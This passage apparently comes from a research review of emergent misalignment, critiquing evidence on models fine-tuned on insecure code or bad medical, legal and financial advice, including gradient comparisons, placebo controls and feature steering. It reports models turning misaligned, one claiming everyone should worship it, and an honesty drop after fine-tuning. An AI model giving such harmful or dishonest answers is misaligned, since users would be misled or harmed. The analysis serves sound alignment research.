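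Giordani has some evidence that the framing affects what a model learns. The insecure-code dataset and its educational version contain identical answers. Giordani computed the gradient that each example would produce in the parent and found that gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed.

The opposition may be an artefact, however, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. Suppose that every insecure-code gradient is m + e and every educational one is m − e, with m perpendicular to e and ten times as long. The two have a cosine of 0.98, so training on either dataset would change the model in almost the same way. Subtracting the overall mean, m, leaves e and −e, which have a cosine of −1. If Giordani took the mean over both datasets together, the result shows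 that the framing makes a difference, but not that the two datasets change the model in opposite directions.

Prompts from outside medicine are another test, because knowledge of bad medical answers should matter less there. Domingues and colleagues count a response as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the harmful content are outside the training domain, so bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't count. They sort every test item into one of 15 subjects and remove the items whose subject matches the training data. For example, they remove requests for malware when testing a model trained on insecure code. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, they drop that behaviour for the dataset.

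An internal diff on unrelated prompts still needs the placebo for comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts. They interpret this as generalization from the training, but a constant offset that represents only "medicine" would produce the same similarity. If the placebo's shifts were just as similar across the two sets of prompts, the similarity would be weak evidence about harm.

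Steering can test whether a direction affects behaviour outside the training domain. From the 200 features that rose most in each model, Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 whose descriptions seemed relevant to misalignment and added each one to models trained on good advice. About 20% of these features made the models misaligned on open-ended questions, while features drawn at random from the same 200 almost never did. A jailbreak-persona feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it induced misalignment, so even a diff against a placebo is a poor guide to which features matter.

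Adding a feature shows what behavior it can cause, but we have to subtract it from the test model to learn whether the misalignment depends on it. When added, one of Gemma 2 9B's strongest features made the model say that everyone should worship it. Subtracting that feature from the medical, legal and security models cut their misaligned answers from 17–28% to about 1%. Because the feature matters in all three models, it is unlikely to be knowledge of bad medical answers. The best evidence for a disposition separate from that knowledge would be a medical model that, with the feature subtracted, still gave bad medical advice but behaved well on everything else.

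Researchers can also steer the test model with a direction taken from its parent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on the MASK honesty test from 56% to 46%. Adding the parent's honesty direction raised the score to 79% or 75%, depending on the steering method. The test model could evidently still answer honestly, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the drop. The paper infers that the fine-tune did not rotate the honesty direction, but a vector can work without exactly matching the model's own direction. Both scores are also well above the parent's, so the steering did more than reverse the fine-tune's effect. A model trained on prudent financial advice would show whether the ten-point drop depended on the advice being bad.
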